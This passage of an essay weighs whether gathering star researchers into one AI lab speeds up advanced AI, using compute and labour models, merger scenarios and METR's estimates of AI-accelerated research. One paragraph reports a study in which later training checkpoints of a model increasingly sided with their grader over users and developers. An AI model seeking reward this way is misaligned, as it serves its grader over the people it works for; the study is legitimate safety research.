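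Depending on one employer is a further risk. The post pointed out that Anthropic didn't own its computers and might lose access to them if its supplier became a competitor. A large safety team there would then have less computing power. The post also warned that after an AI disaster the public might regard anyone from a frontier lab as tainted, much as some people regard oil-company employees who tried to cut emissions. A commenter objected that Christiano, Irving and Barnes had all moved easily into independent work. Their moves are good evidence about the past, but the warning was about how people would react after a disaster.

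### Safety research between organisations

Researchers can get some of the benefits of gathering without sharing an employer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a paper by Teun van der Weij and six others. Four of the seven work at Apollo, a safety research organisation. The others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. It gives a mathematical way to measure which training pressures make a trait, such as seeking reward for its own sake, more or less common. If developers know which pressure produces an unwanted trait, they can try to change that part of the training. The broader research agenda belongs to the Apollo authors alone, so the other authors could help develop and test the method without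 endorsing Apollo's views on AI risk.

Some collaborations also give outsiders access to a lab's models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. Six of the eight authors worked at Apollo, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation to study unreleased versions of o3. A company can refuse or withdraw this access, so outsiders can rely on it less than the company's own staff can.

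Once researchers publish a finding like this, labs that did nothing to produce it can use it too, but each needs skilled safety staff of its own to do so. To apply van der Weij's method, for example, someone has to measure how often a trait appears at different stages of that lab's training, using models and data that outsiders can't see. If the trait is spreading, someone also has to work out how to change the training and persuade colleagues to accept the delay or any loss of performance.

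Gathering many safety researchers together therefore does less harm if they publish their results and every other lab keeps enough specialists to apply them. Forecasters should also predict new safety findings separately from safety improvements at a particular lab. New findings are most likely to come from large research groups and collaborations with access to strong models. Whether a particular lab's models become safer depends more on its own safety staff and how much authority they have to change or delay a training run.

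## Whether gathering researchers brings advanced AI sooner

Gathering researchers brings advanced AI sooner only if it moves up the date when the first lab builds a given capability. A lab can climb the rankings without changing that date, because a rival might have built the same thing in the same month.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI will reach some milestone in 36 months at the current pace, with half of its progress coming from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If gathering researchers raises algorithmic progress across the whole field by 10%, total progress rises by 5%:

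new waiting time = 36 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 34.3 months

If algorithms supply half of overall progress, the milestone arrives about 1.7 months sooner. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) provides a rough check on that share. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace on its own, which implies that algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of the total. At two-thirds, the milestone would arrive 2.25 months sooner.

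A 10% rise in algorithmic progress would be hard to achieve, though. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 10% more progress requires every researcher in the field to become about 19% more productive. That is near the top of the range that the studies of scientific coauthors implied, and gathering stars changes the colleagues of only a small minority of researchers.

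The gain may also fade. Cotra points out that each improvement in algorithms takes more work to find than the last, so labs have to keep adding labour and compute to maintain a steady pace. A one-off rise in productivity would speed up progress for a while before the old pace returned. If the 5% increase lasted only a year, the milestone would arrive 0.6 months sooner.

### Losses at the labs that stars leave

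The 10% in the example is the field's gain after subtracting what other labs lose. Suppose one lab produces 40% of the field's algorithmic progress, and gathering star researchers raises its output by 25%. Before counting losses elsewhere, that adds 10% to the field's progress. But the stars came from the labs that produce the other 60%, and the table shows the effect of those labs slowing down.

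| Slowdown at the other labs | Change in the field's algorithmic progress | Arrival of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10% | 1.7 months sooner |
| 10% | +4% | 0.7 months sooner |
| 17% | None | No change |
| 25% | −5% | 0.9 months later |

These calculations assume that an idea from any lab soon helps all of them. If labs kept every idea secret, the date of the milestone would depend only on the fastest lab. The leading lab could then reach the milestone sooner by hiring from the labs behind it, even if the field as a whole produced less.

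The opposite happens when a follower hires from the leader. Suppose the leader is 36 months from the milestone and the follower is 42 months away. The recruits speed up the follower by 10%, which cuts its time to 38.2 months, and their departure slows the leader by 2%, which extends its time to 36.7 months. The gap narrows from six months to a month and a half, but the leader still reaches the milestone first, three weeks later than it would have. Meta's hiring from OpenAI in 2025 could have had this effect, even if it helped Meta.

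In an online forum, Coelho asked how many of the best researchers would have to quit to halve frontier progress over the next year, if labs could replace them immediately. In the first example, algorithms supply half of progress, so the departures would have to stop algorithmic progress altogether. A smaller slowdown in algorithms would be enough only if the departures also disrupted the training runs that turn computing power into better models. This counts against the view that a few people determine the pace.

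### What could speed up the field or slow it down

Gathering researchers in one lab might reduce duplicated work. In the earlier example, two secretive labs ran 20 experiments between them but tested only 14 different ideas. Removing the overlap would be like giving them 43% more research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress would rise by about 17%, and the milestone would arrive nearly three months sooner. But a few recruits can't remove all the overlap, because they only know what their old lab had tried by the day they left, and the two labs go on repeating each other's work after that.

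Choosing better experiments is a more promising way to speed up progress because it doesn't need extra chips. If researchers learned 10% more from the same experiments by criticising each other's plans, algorithmic progress would speed up by the full 10%. But they would bring advanced AI 1.7 months sooner only if they caused the same improvement at every lab, or at least at the leading ones.

Interrupted projects can delay advanced AI. If departures stop the leading lab's main project for three months and the next lab is one month behind, the milestone slips by only one month, because the second lab reaches it first. Close competition therefore limits the delay from any one lab's troubles. It does less to limit the speedup from one lab's recruiting, because a leader that speeds up reaches the milestone sooner whether or not another lab is close behind.

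The effect of secrecy is harder to measure, but labs clearly think their private knowledge would help rivals. When METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When a researcher leaves a lab that publishes for one that keeps its findings private, the rest of the field loses access to their future work.

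Fewer approaches matter most when the milestone depends on an idea nobody has had yet. In the earlier example, one large lab had a 40% chance of a breakthrough, and two independent smaller labs had a combined chance of about 44%. If those are chances per year, the average wait is 2.5 years with the large lab and about 2.3 years with the two smaller ones, a difference of two and a half months. That difference is larger than the gain in the first example, so a modest loss of variety could outweigh a respectable gain in productivity.

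### How rivals respond

One lab's recruitment can also change what its rivals spend, and the effect on timing depends on what they buy. Larger bonuses to keep their staff go to researchers who would have done much the same work anyway, and research slows down if that money comes out of the budget for chips.

If rivals instead respond by adding computing power, advanced AI could arrive sooner. Ten per cent more research compute across the field would speed up algorithmic progress by about 4.4% under Greenblatt's formula, and bring the 36-month milestone forward by about three weeks. This is difficult in the short run because chip factories can make only so many chips, and labs that bid against each other mostly raise the price. A lab can add research compute faster by moving chips from serving customers to research. Over several years, higher demand should also lead to more factories.

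Competition can change when a model is released without changing when its capabilities first exist. A company that fears falling behind may shorten its safety tests and launch a model a month early, even though its own staff were already using it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a country with a larger lead has less incentive to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) By the same logic, a hiring spree that helps a lagging company catch up should intensify competition between companies, while one that puts the leader further ahead might let it slow down. The leader might not slow down, though, if it wants to win by as much as possible.

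### Merging the labs into one project

The most extreme way to gather researchers is to merge labs into a single national or Western project. Unlike hiring, a merger also pools the labs' chips, which could matter more than any benefit the researchers get from working together.

If three equal labs merged, they could train one model with three times the computing power that any of them had alone. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a single lab would need eight to ten months to triple its own. If compute accounts for half of progress, the merger's threefold increase would be equal to four to five months of total progress. The benefit would be smaller if the labs were unequal. A lab that already had half the combined chips would only double its computing power, which is equal to about three months of progress.

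That gain comes only once. To merge, engineers would have to combine three sets of software and chips spread across many sites, and the leaders of three companies would have to settle who was in charge, which is when status conflict is most likely. If frontier work stopped for five months while they did this, the whole gain would be lost.

A research note that Forethought calls rough leaves open whether the benefits of pooled compute would outweigh the drawbacks. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. It might also respond by speeding up or centralising its own work, which could bring the first advanced AI sooner even if the merger slowed the West.

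Overall, Forethought is very unsure whether centralising would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be bad. Its main reason, which is unrelated to speed, is that one project would hold far more power than any of several competitors. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later examined the idea of a project run jointly by governments, but describes most of that research as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications.

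The obvious precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It brought many of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. It also shows that a concentrated group can change course quickly. When researchers there learned in 1944 that their simpler bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium from reactors, the laboratory was reorganised around a different design within weeks.

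But the physicists were only part of the programme. Most of the money went to huge plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. By May 1945 the uranium bomb was ready except for its uranium, and there wasn't enough of that until July. More talent at Los Alamos couldn't have shortened that wait. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to a bomb. Chips limit AI progress much as uranium limited the bomb in 1945.

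The Manhattan Project is also a poor comparison because it took over from small, poorly funded research groups and gave them almost unlimited resources. AI labs already have enormous budgets, so merging them would add much less. The Manhattan Project also pursued several approaches at once. It tried different ways of enriching uranium while producing plutonium, and it developed two kinds of bomb. A merged AI project could do the same, but only if its leaders kept funding approaches they expected to fail.

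### When AI systems do the research

The calculations so far assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

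The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% because of the redactions.

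Even so, AI's effect on the pace of progress looks much larger than any that gathering researchers could have. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used the overall pace to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. The table uses the same method, with algorithms supplying half of progress and with equal weights on labour and research compute. It attributes the whole speed-up to AI, and all figures are multiples of the earlier pace.

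| Cause of the speed-up | Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, if everyone gains 20% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| AI at Anthropic, lowest estimate | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| AI at Anthropic, other labs' models included | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| AI at Anthropic, main estimate | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| AI at Anthropic, highest estimate | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

Cotra estimates a productivity gain of perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra doubts that the company could have matched this gain by hiring, however many people it added, because one person working ten times as fast avoids the coordination that ten people need.

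Tadepalli thinks the table's method overstates AI's contribution. A lab whose researchers have more to test has an incentive to buy more research compute, which also speeds up progress. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers must be 7.4 times as productive to triple algorithmic progress if research compute doesn't change, but only 4.2 times as productive if the lab also doubles it. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers this from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal data, but the objection to treating research compute as fixed is reasonable.

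The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities. This is weaker evidence than METR's assessment because it comes from the lab's own head rather than an outside evaluator.

If AI does double the pace of progress, gathering researchers will bring milestones forward by less time. A milestone 36 months away would then be 18 months away, and a further 5% speedup from gathering would bring it forward by less than a month instead of 1.7 months. The star researchers may be producing more than ever, but their advantage would have less time to add up.

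### Research taste when AI writes the code

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped more with engineering tasks, such as writing code and fixing bugs, than with scientific ones, such as choosing among ideas and allocating compute. However, the workshop behind the paper took place in July 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

More recent figures also show uneven abilities, but the strengths and weaknesses no longer divide neatly between engineering and science. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers how its agents performed on real research tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running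 models. In an earlier report in the series, from September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

As long as people make those choices, AI can make their judgement more valuable. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments and one proposal in five would yield an insight.

| Proposals ready to run | Insights if the lab chooses at random | Insights with perfect judgement |
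|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 200 | 2 | 10 |

When agents write the code for 200 proposals instead of 20, perfect judgement adds eight insights rather than two. Nobody has perfect judgement, but a researcher who chooses somewhat better than colleagues also gains a larger advantage when there are more proposals.

That advantage shrinks if the lab gets enough chips to run most of the proposals instead of choosing among them, or if AI learns to do the choosing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is much easier than setting a lab's direction. But a lab can make as many copies of a model with good taste as its chips allow, which it can't do with a person.

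This doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for gathering many elite researchers. If one excellent researcher can direct hundreds of agents, a second with the same instincts will mostly approve the same proposals. In that case, the first becomes more valuable to the lab, but a tenth may become less so.

Access to better AI tools gives star researchers a new reason to move to the leading lab. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. If a star would be four times as productive with the leader's unreleased model but only twice as productive with a rival's, moving to the leader would double the star's output even without help from colleagues there. AI agents could also replace some of the assistants and engineers a star leaves behind, reducing the usual loss of productivity after a move. The field would gain less than this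 suggests if the newcomer's agents used chips that other researchers' agents needed.
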